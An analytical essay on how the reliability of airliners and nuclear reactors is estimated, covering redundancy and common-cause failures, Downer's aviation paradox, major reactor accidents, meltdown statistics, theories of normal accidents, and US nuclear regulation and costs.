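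No manufacturer can show by testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that a billion hours is more than 114,000 years, and a single test unit would have to run for all of it without failing. For 95% confidence, by the rule of three, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years with one unit or 342 years with a thousand units running day and night.

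Engineers try to close the gap with redundancy, which means installing duplicate parts so that the system survives the failure of one. Suppose that a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, and that an identical part can do its job. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. By the rule of three, testing one part to 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which may be practical. Testing the pair directly to 0.00000001 would take about 300 million. The multiplication therefore lets a manufacturer claim far more reliability than it has seen in any test, but it depends entirely on the failures being independent.

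### When the backups fail together

A common-cause failure is one in which several duplicate parts fail for the same reason. Suppose a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing, and 1% of its failures come from a cause that also disables its duplicate. The chance of losing both is then about 0.000001, which is 100 times higher than if the failures were independent. Adding a third identical part exposed to the same cause hardly helps. It would reduce the risk to one in a trillion if the failures were independent, but the shared cause still has about a one in a million chance of disabling all three.

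*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several cases in which backups failed together. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a warning of such a failure as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after gliding out of the ash. On another airliner, the same maintenance workers had left the oil seals off all three engines. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, ran the same software on its main and backup guidance computers. A number too large for the software to handle shut down the backup and then the main computer.

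A failing part can also damage its backups. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the designers had considered losing all three practically impossible. The crew steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines, and many of the people aboard survived the crash landing.

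Adding backups can even make an aircraft more dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one engine to fly, with engines that each have a one in ten chance of failing on a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion is about 2.0%, and the chance of losing both without one is about 0.8%, so the total risk is 2.8%. With four engines, there is almost no chance of losing them all without an explosion, but the extra engines make an explosion more likely, so the total risk rises to about 3.9%. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with real and much smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with four.

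Engineers try to make backups independent by keeping them apart and designing them differently. For example, an aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Experiments suggest that different designs fail together less often than identical ones, but more often than fully independent ones would. Measuring exactly how often would require the same impossibly long tests that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

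### Downer's explanation

The calculations should therefore be unreliable, but airliners have turned out to be about as safe as predicted. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. He argues that the reliability does not come from the calculations, although the official paperwork implies that it does.

His explanation begins with service experience, the record of how aircraft have performed in real use. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for many hours a day, so they encounter rare combinations of events that no test would have included. A few thousand flights exposed a weakness in the Comet that its tests had missed.

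An old aircraft's safety record is little help in predicting a new one's unless the two are alike. Downer thinks they usually are, because the industry is reluctant to depart from designs whose behaviour is known from long use. He calls this design stability. Electronic flight controls and lightweight composite materials would have saved airlines fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both for decades. He argues that regulators look at how a new airliner's predecessors performed, check that the changes will do no harm, and then assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable.

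This explains how regulators can predict reliability, but not how airliners became reliable. Downer attributes that to recursive practice, a term he takes from the historian Edward Constant for repeatedly investigating failures and correcting the design. The Comet is one of his examples, although he repeats the popular version of the window story. Many of the lessons are narrow, such as how cracks spread between particular rivets in salty air, and may be useless on a very different aircraft. Keeping the design stable lets the lessons accumulate.

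If Downer is right, the industry spent about 70 years making one kind of aircraft reliable and did not discover a general method for building very reliable machines. A manufacturer with a very different design would have to start almost from the beginning. Downer wrote the paper mainly to argue that regulators of nuclear reactors are in that position. His account also includes no way to shorten the early years, when the accidents that engineers learn from are most frequent.

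### Concorde as a test

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British Airways and Air France flew from 1976 to 2003, is a rough test of this theory. It cruised at more than twice the speed of an ordinary jet, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted down for landing. Only 14 entered service. One crashed after take-off from Paris in July 2000, killing everyone aboard. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should not have approved it.

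He compares about 50,000 Concorde flights with about 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. The 737 figure looks much too high. Boeing had delivered about 4,400 of them by 2003, and the average number in service over those 27 years was probably nearer 2,000. Each would have had to make 11 or 12 flights a day to reach 232 million. Five or six a day is more believable, and would give a total of about 100 million. The Concorde figure may be too low, because British Airways alone counted almost 50,000 flights. Air France's flights could bring the total to about 80,000.

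Even with these corrections, Concorde was probably more dangerous than an ordinary airliner, but one crash is too little evidence to tell by how much. Its record of one fatal crash in 50,000 to 80,000 flights is far worse than Barnett's worldwide risk of one death in 1.3 million boardings for 1988–1997. If Concorde had been as safe as that worldwide average, it would still have had a 4% to 6% chance of at least one such crash. If it had been as safe as airliners in rich countries in the 1990s, the chance would have been about 1%.

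Before the Paris crash, Concorde had flown for 24 years without killing a passenger. By the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash could only show that the crash rate was probably below about one in 17,000, a rate that would be terrible for an airliner.

### Objections to Downer

Some writers on engineering think such doubts about tests are overdone. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers want useful knowledge, even if it is not perfectly true, and Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees that this is true of most machines, but replies that a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no room for error, so a small mistake about how a test relates to real flying can invalidate it.

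Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi challenge Downer on design stability. They found that many aviation engineers saw the Boeing 787's composite structure as a radical innovation. Downer answers that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. His reply is not very satisfying, because if designs are classed as stable or radical according to how safe they turn out to be, no evidence could disprove the theory. To test it, someone would have to judge how new each design was before knowing its safety record.

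A small change to a design can also be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of one of the world's most familiar airliners, and two of them crashed within five months. Regulators who rely on a design's history still have to work out which changes matter, using only tests and analysis.

Service experience is also weaker evidence than Downer suggests. If the 737 made about 100 million flights averaging an hour and a half, it flew about 150 million hours. Even if one of its systems had never caused a crash in that time, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 20 per billion hours, or 20 times the target of one per billion. The record can show that all the systems together are about as safe as regulators intended, but not that any one of them meets the target.

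Downer's theory also covers only the aircraft, and much of the improvement since the 1960s came from elsewhere. Downer cites an NTSB estimate that 43% of fatal airliner accidents begin with pilot error. Barnett suggests that collision-warning devices, better training and the work of the FAA and the NTSB have all helped, although his study did not measure their separate effects. Some of these, such as crew training, could help on an aircraft of any design, but others depended on new equipment, which the industry added while keeping the basic shape of its aircraft.

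The calculations may also deserve more credit. Working through every way a system might fail can lead engineers to separate two pipes or add a valve, even if the probability they calculate is wrong. Downer accepts that these methods are useful for design. His argument is strongest against treating the calculated probability as proof of reliability, especially for a machine that nobody has used before.

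### The US record since January 2025

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the first major fatal crash of a US passenger airline since February 2009. After the crash, Fortune (2025) cited Barnett's figures, which show that flying had become much safer. One crash does not undo that trend, but it shows that the danger of such a collision remained despite a long run of safe years.

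The NTSB found that the collision was preventable and made 50 safety recommendations. One would require many more aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft and warns the crew of a possible collision. In the board's simulations, this equipment could have alerted the airline pilots 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before.

In September 2026 the board called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations "unacceptable" (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). The FAA had ordered steps to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six more. It had not said whether it would require the warning equipment.

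## The accident record of nuclear power

People draw opposite conclusions from nuclear power's accident record depending on whether they count deaths or meltdowns. Nuclear power has killed very few people for the electricity it produces, but its reactors have melted down more often than forecasters expected. A manager working on Chinese infrastructure once told an expert forum that the practices that made flying safe could do the same for nuclear power, but Downer, who reports the remark, disagrees.

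### Deaths per unit of electricity

One way to compare energy sources is by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives these rates, which cover accidents and air pollution but leave out climate change:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
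| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | about 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The coal and gas figures come from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have good pollution controls. Newer research suggests that fossil fuels kill four to nine times as many people worldwide as those rates imply. The nuclear figure is also incomplete. It counts only deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, while the wind and solar figures include deaths from construction accidents.

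The nuclear calculation assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, and divides the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. All but one of the Fukushima deaths, or 84% of the total, came from the stress and disruption of the evacuation.

The Chernobyl toll is much less certain. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* puts the confirmed deaths at under 100 and the likely total at 300 to 500. In 2005 the World Health Organization estimated that the accident might eventually kill 4,000 people, and other estimates from the period ran from 16,000 to 60,000. The large estimates are based on the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The United Nations committee on radiation found no convincing sign of extra cancers in the general population, apart from thyroid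 cancer in people exposed as children. But a few thousand extra cases, spread over decades and several countries, would be hard to detect among the cancers people get anyway.

The choice of estimate changes the nuclear death rate considerably, if the Fukushima toll stays the same:

| Deaths assumed from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
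| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |

Even at the highest estimate, nuclear power's death rate is about a fifth of that of gas and less than a thirtieth of that of coal. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 290,000 people to match the rate for gas, and about 2.4 million to match the rate for coal. The comparison with wind and solar depends more on the estimate used, since nuclear power's death rate is level with theirs at the lowest estimates and many times higher at the highest.

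A single disaster can change a comparison of death rates, as it did for hydropower. The Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975 and killed about 171,000 people. Without that accident, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour, the same as wind's. A low death rate is weaker evidence of safety for a technology that could have a rare but enormous accident, because the worst accident may not have happened yet.

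### The 1975 forecast

American officials tried to estimate the risk of a reactor disaster before one had happened. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

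Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led a team that tried to calculate the probability of a nuclear accident. The work took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project when it replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator in 1975, and that year it published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. WASH-1400 was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, a calculation of accident probability that combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts.

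The main danger is that the fuel in the core will overheat and melt. Shutting down the reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the fuel still has to be cooled.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to work out how cooling might fail. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to pumps, valves and human mistakes. In an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, this sequence will melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team did the same for thousands of sequences and combined the results into an estimate of one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years.

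The team expected the typical core melt to kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in the United States.

Operating experience could not confirm any of this. US commercial reactors of the kind the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could only show that core melts were probably less frequent than one per 67 reactor-years.

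Rasmussen's team also used a version of the argument from past technologies. It refused to estimate the danger from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000 by multiplying the risk of one reactor by 1,000, arguing that cars and aircraft had become safer as people built more of them and gained experience.

The team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every kind of accident, but thought it had probably not missed any that would change the overall risk much. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, an NRC review group, replied that no list of possible accidents could ever be complete and called the study's margins of error "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a defence of the study, accepted that the margins might be too narrow but disputed the word "greatly".

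### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979 with a small fault that stopped two pumps. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), describes what happened next. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that could have warned the operators. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out water, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut.

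At Three Mile Island in 1979, cooling water escaped from the reactor for 140 minutes. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill with water. Because it seemed to be filling, they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded inside the containment building, but the building held. Nobody died directly from the accident, and later studies found no clear link between it and illness among people living nearby.

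The accident disproved the assumption that operators would know what was going wrong. Their procedures had relied on a quick and correct diagnosis, so a wrong one could lead them to take the wrong steps. The industry then wrote new procedures that tell operators how to respond to a symptom, such as low water, whatever its cause. This lesson was useful at reactors of many designs.

According to Perrow, the industry had only about 500 reactor-years of experience by then, less than 35 with reactors as large as this one. At the rate WASH-1400 estimated, the chance of a core melt within 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%. The industry may have been unlucky, or the estimate may have been too low. But the accident fits WASH-1400's forecast that most core melts would do little harm to the public.

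### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 had a dangerous flaw. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, which produced more heat and more steam. In most Western reactors, losing water slows the reaction. The Chernobyl reactor also had no containment building, so the explosion released radioactive material straight into the air.

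The Chernobyl accident killed two workers almost immediately, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness in the following weeks. The Soviet government did not warn people nearby, and children drank contaminated milk. The government admitted the accident only after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Findings by the United Nations committee on atomic radiation imply that radiation caused about 4,800 cases of thyroid cancer, which most patients survive, in people who were under 18 at the time. An earlier warning could have prevented many of these cases.

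Three years before the Chernobyl accident, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a serious loss of coolant in this type of reactor was "practically impossible" because it had more than 1,000 separate cooling circuits. The physicist M. V. Ramana quotes him in a 2011 article reprinted in the Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012). The official was writing about leaks, and the accident began with a surge of power, so it is a little unfair to judge his statement by it. But he had also claimed that the circuits made the whole reactor safer, and they did nothing to prevent a runaway reaction in the core they all cooled.

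### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the one that followed was about 15 metres high. It flooded the basements that held the backup generators and damaged fuel tanks and electrical equipment. The batteries could supply power for only a few hours, and fuel melted in three reactors.

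Each reactor had several ways to remove heat, but the tsunami disabled them all in a common-cause failure. The zirconium tubes meant to contain the fuel then made the accident worse. The hot zirconium reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded.

More than 160,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation and 2,313 to the evacuation, though the evacuation deaths are hard to separate from the effects of the earthquake and tsunami. Nobody knows how many people would have died if they had stayed. Inkstick, a security magazine, reports damage estimates of close to $200 billion or more, a cost that deaths per terawatt-hour do not include.

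The mistake was to assume that the backups would fail independently. Ramana found the same assumption in the risk assessment for the EPR, a newer French design. Its maker, Areva, calculated that a total loss of outside power would lead to core damage only once in 12 million reactor-years. Areva treated the other failures as mostly random, although a flood or earthquake that cuts the power can also destroy the backups.

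### How often reactors melt

By January 2026 the world's power reactors had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years of operation, according to the IAEA. If a core melted once every 20,000 reactor-years on average, one would expect about one accident in that time, but there have been three major ones.

To see how surprising that is, suppose that accidents happen independently and that the expected number is exactly one. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each outcome:

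- no accidents: e⁻¹ = 36.8%
- one accident: e⁻¹ = 36.8%
- two accidents: e⁻¹ / 2 = 18.4%

These add up to 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of three or more. So the record is evidence against the estimate, but too weak to refute it. The same calculation just after Fukushima, when reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, would have given 4%. The chance has doubled since then only because reactors have gone 15 years without another meltdown.

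Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Three in 20,551 reactor-years is a rate of one in about 6,900 per reactor-year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 2,300 to one in 33,000. WASH-1400 gave its accident probabilities a margin of error of about a factor of five either way. Applying that margin to its core-melt estimate gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000, which includes the observed rate.

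The answer also depends on whether one counts accidents or meltdowns. Five reactors melted down in the three accidents, but one tsunami caused three of those meltdowns. If all five had been independent, the chance of seeing so many would be only about 0.4%, but treating them that way would repeat the mistake that made the Fukushima backups look safe.

WASH-1400 also covered only American designs. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the team never studied, and excluding that accident leaves two. At the rate in WASH-1400, the chance of two or more accidents is about 26% in 20,000 reactor-years, and somewhat lower in the shorter time that reactors of the types it covered have run. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were similar to ones in the United States, although the tsunami risk was particular to its site. The United States alone has had one accident of this kind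 in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one in that time, at the same rate, is about 22%.

Downer cites historical accident rates that are about 6 to 15 times the WASH-1400 estimate. Ramana counted five damaged reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. Taebi and colleagues gave a range from one per 1,300 to one per 3,600, depending on what counts as an accident.

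The years since Fukushima give a rough check on these rates. Reactors ran for about 5,500 reactor-years between the accident and January 2026 without another core melt. The chance of that would be about 22% at a rate of one in 3,600 reactor-years, and between 1% and 2% at one in 1,300. The highest rate therefore looks too high for today's reactors, either because they have become safer or because the rate includes minor damage that few people would call a meltdown.

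There is some evidence that the industry has improved. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. It estimated that, with 388 reactors in operation, there was a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

Forecasters have become more optimistic too. Peach Bottom, an older American reactor, had a calculated rate of about one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Areva claims one in 1.6 million years for the EPR, and Westinghouse claims one in 2 million for its AP1000. By the rule of three, confirming Areva's figure would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident. If all 417 reactors that the IAEA (2026) listed as operating in July were EPRs, they would need about 11,500 years to accumulate that much operation. In *NUREG-1150*, a later study than WASH-1400, the NRC itself advised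 caution about any calculated rate below one in 100,000 years, because the analysts might have missed something.

### Why reactors are harder to know than airliners

Downer argues that regulators cannot know a reactor's reliability as well as an airliner's. There are few reactors and their designs vary widely, so engineers have little relevant service experience.

The world had about 400 reactors before Fukushima. Downer points out that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, the record would still be about ten times too short to prove the reliability that regulators require. The shortage is less obvious when measured in hours, because the 20,551 reactor-years come to about 180 million, slightly more than the roughly 150 million that the Boeing 737 probably flew between 1976 and 2003. But the reactor hours are spread over the whole history of a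 varied industry, while the 737 hours come from one family of similar aircraft.

Reactors differ in how they cool the fuel and control the reaction, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders also adapt plants of the same type to local conditions, such as the risk of floods or earthquakes. Designs therefore vary and change much more in nuclear power than in aviation, so a good record at one plant is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

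This variety also gives people a reason to dismiss accidents elsewhere. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes a common foreign response as "we don't build our reactors that way". After Chernobyl, that was largely true in the West. But Downer observes that if an accident at one plant is irrelevant to the others, so are that plant's years of safe operation.

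Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and calculations, and may never learn from experience whether the calculations were right. Recursive practice is also weaker than in aviation, because there are fewer failures to study and fewer similar plants to correct. Downer concludes that reactors are probably less reliable than airliners, for the same reasons that their reliability is harder to know.

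His argument about prediction is convincing, but he may underrate what the industry can learn. The new procedures after Three Mile Island did not depend on the details of one design, and neither does the lesson that a plant should not keep all its backup generators where one flood can reach them. A country could also reduce the variety of its reactors by building many copies of one design, though a flaw in that design would then affect all of them.

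Downer recommends planning for accidents instead of relying on calculations that they are too unlikely to matter. Governments could study the consequences of a major release, as Brookhaven did in 1957, prepare for larger evacuations, and avoid putting many reactors on one site. *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011) similarly recommends what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which considers the worst that could happen as well as how likely it is. Such planning could make a meltdown less harmful, but it would make one less likely only where it led to better sites.

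### Whether some accidents are inevitable

Perrow thought there was a more basic problem than a shortage of data. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, in the sense that separate small failures can interact in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can work out what is wrong.

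Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A closed valve, a stuck valve and a misleading light were each minor, but together they left the operators with a false picture of the reactor. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one can fail and interact with the rest. He also thought that such systems need contradictory kinds of management. Operators need freedom to respond to surprises, but tight coupling requires central control, because what one operator does immediately affects everyone else.

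In 1984 Perrow argued that there had not been more nuclear catastrophes because large reactors had not been running for long enough. The Chernobyl explosion two years later strongly supported his prediction. But that reactor had a known tendency to run away and no containment, so the accident is weaker evidence that well-designed plants must fail. Even if accidents are inevitable, they might happen once in 100 years or once in 100,000, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build a reactor.

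Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organizations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected, including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. In these "high-reliability organizations", as they called them, leaders put safety first, staff look for small signs of trouble, and the people closest to a problem can act without waiting for orders. Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations*, summarises their view as a belief that a well-run organization can compensate for "well-known human frailties", so its members don't have to be perfectly rational.

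In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticised both sides. Perrow classified aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing among the safer industries, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they failed, which would make his theory circular.

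The reply from high-reliability research has a similar weakness. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier's crew can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues argue that these systems are loosely coupled, so their good records do not show that skilled management can make a tightly coupled system safe.

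They think the risk depends on the particular design, and that engineers can often remove a danger instead of adding another backup. This is a better guide for a designer than either theory, but it has limits for nuclear power. Engineers can build reactors that give operators more time to think, but the fuel will still produce heat for days after a shutdown. Practice is also harder to get than on an aircraft carrier, where a crew can land aircraft every day and learn from each small mistake. Most reactor operators will never see a core begin to melt outside a simulator.

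## Nuclear regulation and its critics

Some critics of nuclear regulation argue that it has made reactors so expensive that people burn coal and gas instead, and die from the pollution. Others argue that regulators are too close to the industry and miss serious dangers. A regulator can be strict about tiny doses of radiation while neglecting the risk of a tsunami, so both could be right.

### How the United States regulates reactors

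Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress ended this conflict of interest with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which split up the commission. The NRC took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over reactor development.

A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it. Companies originally had to get these permissions separately, so they could finish a plant before learning whether they would be allowed to run it. Since 1989 they have also been able to apply for both at once and use a design the NRC has already certified, a process similar to type certification for aircraft. NRC staff check the safety analysis, a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives its own opinion, and opponents can challenge the application at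 a hearing. NRC inspectors then work at the plant full time.

All this is slow and expensive. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, has said it spent about $500 million preparing its application for design certification.

### The dose rules

American radiation limits are based on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that every dose raises a person's cancer risk in proportion to its size. One rem, the unit of dose used in American rules, adds roughly 5 in 10,000 to the chance of dying from cancer. Under LNT, a tenth of a rem adds a tenth as much, so if 10,000 people each receive that dose, the model predicts half a death.

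The evidence comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs, whose cancer risk rises with dose above about 10 rem. Below that, the extra cancers are too few to detect. The NRC noted in its July 2026 proposal for new radiation rules that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one rem, a study would need about 10 million people who had received that dose and 10 million who had not. When the NRC last made major changes to its rules, in 1991, it relied on LNT as a matter of policy because nobody had convincing evidence of a safe threshold.

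The NRC limits a nuclear worker's dose to 5 rem a year, but under LNT that is not a safe dose. Someone who received it every year for 40 years would have an extra 10% chance of dying from cancer, compared with 0.2% at a tenth of a rem a year. Plants must therefore also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA.

LNT and ALARA together can justify ever more spending. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 workers at a plant each receive a tenth of a rem a year. LNT predicts that each year's exposure will eventually cause 0.05 deaths, or one death for every 20 years of operation. Suppose also that the managers can halve the remaining dose as often as they like, and that each halving adds $250,000 to the plant's annual costs.

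| Halving | Deaths prevented per year of operation | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.025 | $10 million |
| Second | 0.0125 | $20 million |
| Third | 0.00625 | $40 million |
| Fourth | 0.003125 | $80 million |
| Tenth | 0.00005 | $5.1 billion |

If the managers think it reasonable to spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, they will stop after the first halving. But under LNT each halving prevents some fraction of a death, so there is no natural place to stop, and the word "reasonably" specifies no spending limit. If doses of a tenth of a rem were harmless, even the first halving would waste money.

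The NRC now accepts that something like this has happened. In 2021 it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that plants only had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. In its 2026 proposal, the agency argues that plants and inspectors gradually came to expect any available reduction, however small, and that many companies spend far more to avoid a given dose than NRC guidance suggests. The agency changed its mind about the rule after a presidential order and without a new model of the health risk, so its current view is less independent than it looks.

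### The argument that the rules are too strict

*Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), by Jack Devanney, blames LNT and ALARA for much of the industry's failure. Devanney is an engineer who designed oil tankers and then worked on a molten-salt reactor at ThorCon. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, which studies and promotes technological progress, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2021 review of the book.

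Critics argue that ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. Suppose a reactor could produce electricity for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour while coal costs 5 cents. The owner could afford to spend another 2 cents on reducing radiation doses, so a regulator could call that spending reasonable. Any further saving would let the regulator require more spending, and nuclear power would never undercut its rivals. Crawford also thinks the NRC has poor incentives, because people blame it for accidents but give it no credit for cheap, clean electricity.

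As written, ALARA requires plants to weigh the cost of a measure against its benefit to health, not against the price of coal. Devanney and Crawford are instead describing how regulators might behave, and the NRC's admission about unreasonable reductions gives their account some support.

But the savings look small. The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that its new radiation rules would save the industry about $9.53 million a year. American reactors produce about 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the saving is roughly a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Even if the NRC has underestimated it a hundredfold, the saving would be only about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

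The estimate may leave out larger savings on reactors that nobody has designed yet. Devanney also objects to more than ALARA, since he thinks an exaggerated fear of small doses has shaped the rules on accidents. Those rules affect how companies build a plant, and construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity.

### What made reactors expensive

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight cost is the cost of building a plant without interest, as if it were built overnight. In the United States, overnight costs rose steeply for reactors begun after about 1967. They rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea.

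The study concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive. This fits the view that American policy was to blame for rising costs, but the study did not estimate how much of the increase came from safety rules. Costs could also differ between countries because of wages, management or how often the same company builds the same design. Few of the low cost figures from Asia have been independently audited.

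In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes. They began with 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Building the same design again did not lower costs. For three of the four standard designs they studied, the first plant was the cheapest.

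They then broke down the costs of one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987. About 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the labour, materials and equipment for the plant itself. A 1988 government cost database listed many possible reasons, beginning with the growing number of safety rules and standards. It also listed constant design changes, rework and low morale.

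The estimate most relevant to Devanney's argument covers only the steel and concrete containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting or slowing the work, about 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to workers getting less done for other reasons.

The 30% estimate applies to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it can't be applied to the rise in the cost of nuclear power as a whole. The estimate may be too low even for that building, because safety was one reason for the redesign, which let air cool the reactor without help from operators but required a steel shell five times as thick. Changing rules may also have contributed to the low morale.

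Some of the waste had little to do with regulation. According to one set of interviews from the period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. In a survey of six plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of the lost time.

The critics are right that regulation raised costs, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause of the increase. Some of the added cost came from rules that changed while plants were being built. A country could avoid that by setting strict rules before construction starts and keeping them.

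### Deaths from forgone nuclear power

Expensive reactors can cause deaths indirectly, through the power stations that replace them. Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, which closed 10 of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017, after the Fukushima accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (working paper 2019, journal article 2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a statistical model on hourly records from power stations to estimate how much each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

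Coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost in Germany's nuclear phase-out. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the journal version, they estimated the total cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from these deaths.

The closures may also have prevented deaths from accidents. At the historical rate of one major accident in about 6,900 reactor-years, ten reactors would have one about every 690 years. If each accident killed 60,000 people, the highest estimate for Chernobyl, the average would be about 87 deaths a year, less than a tenth of the estimated toll from pollution.

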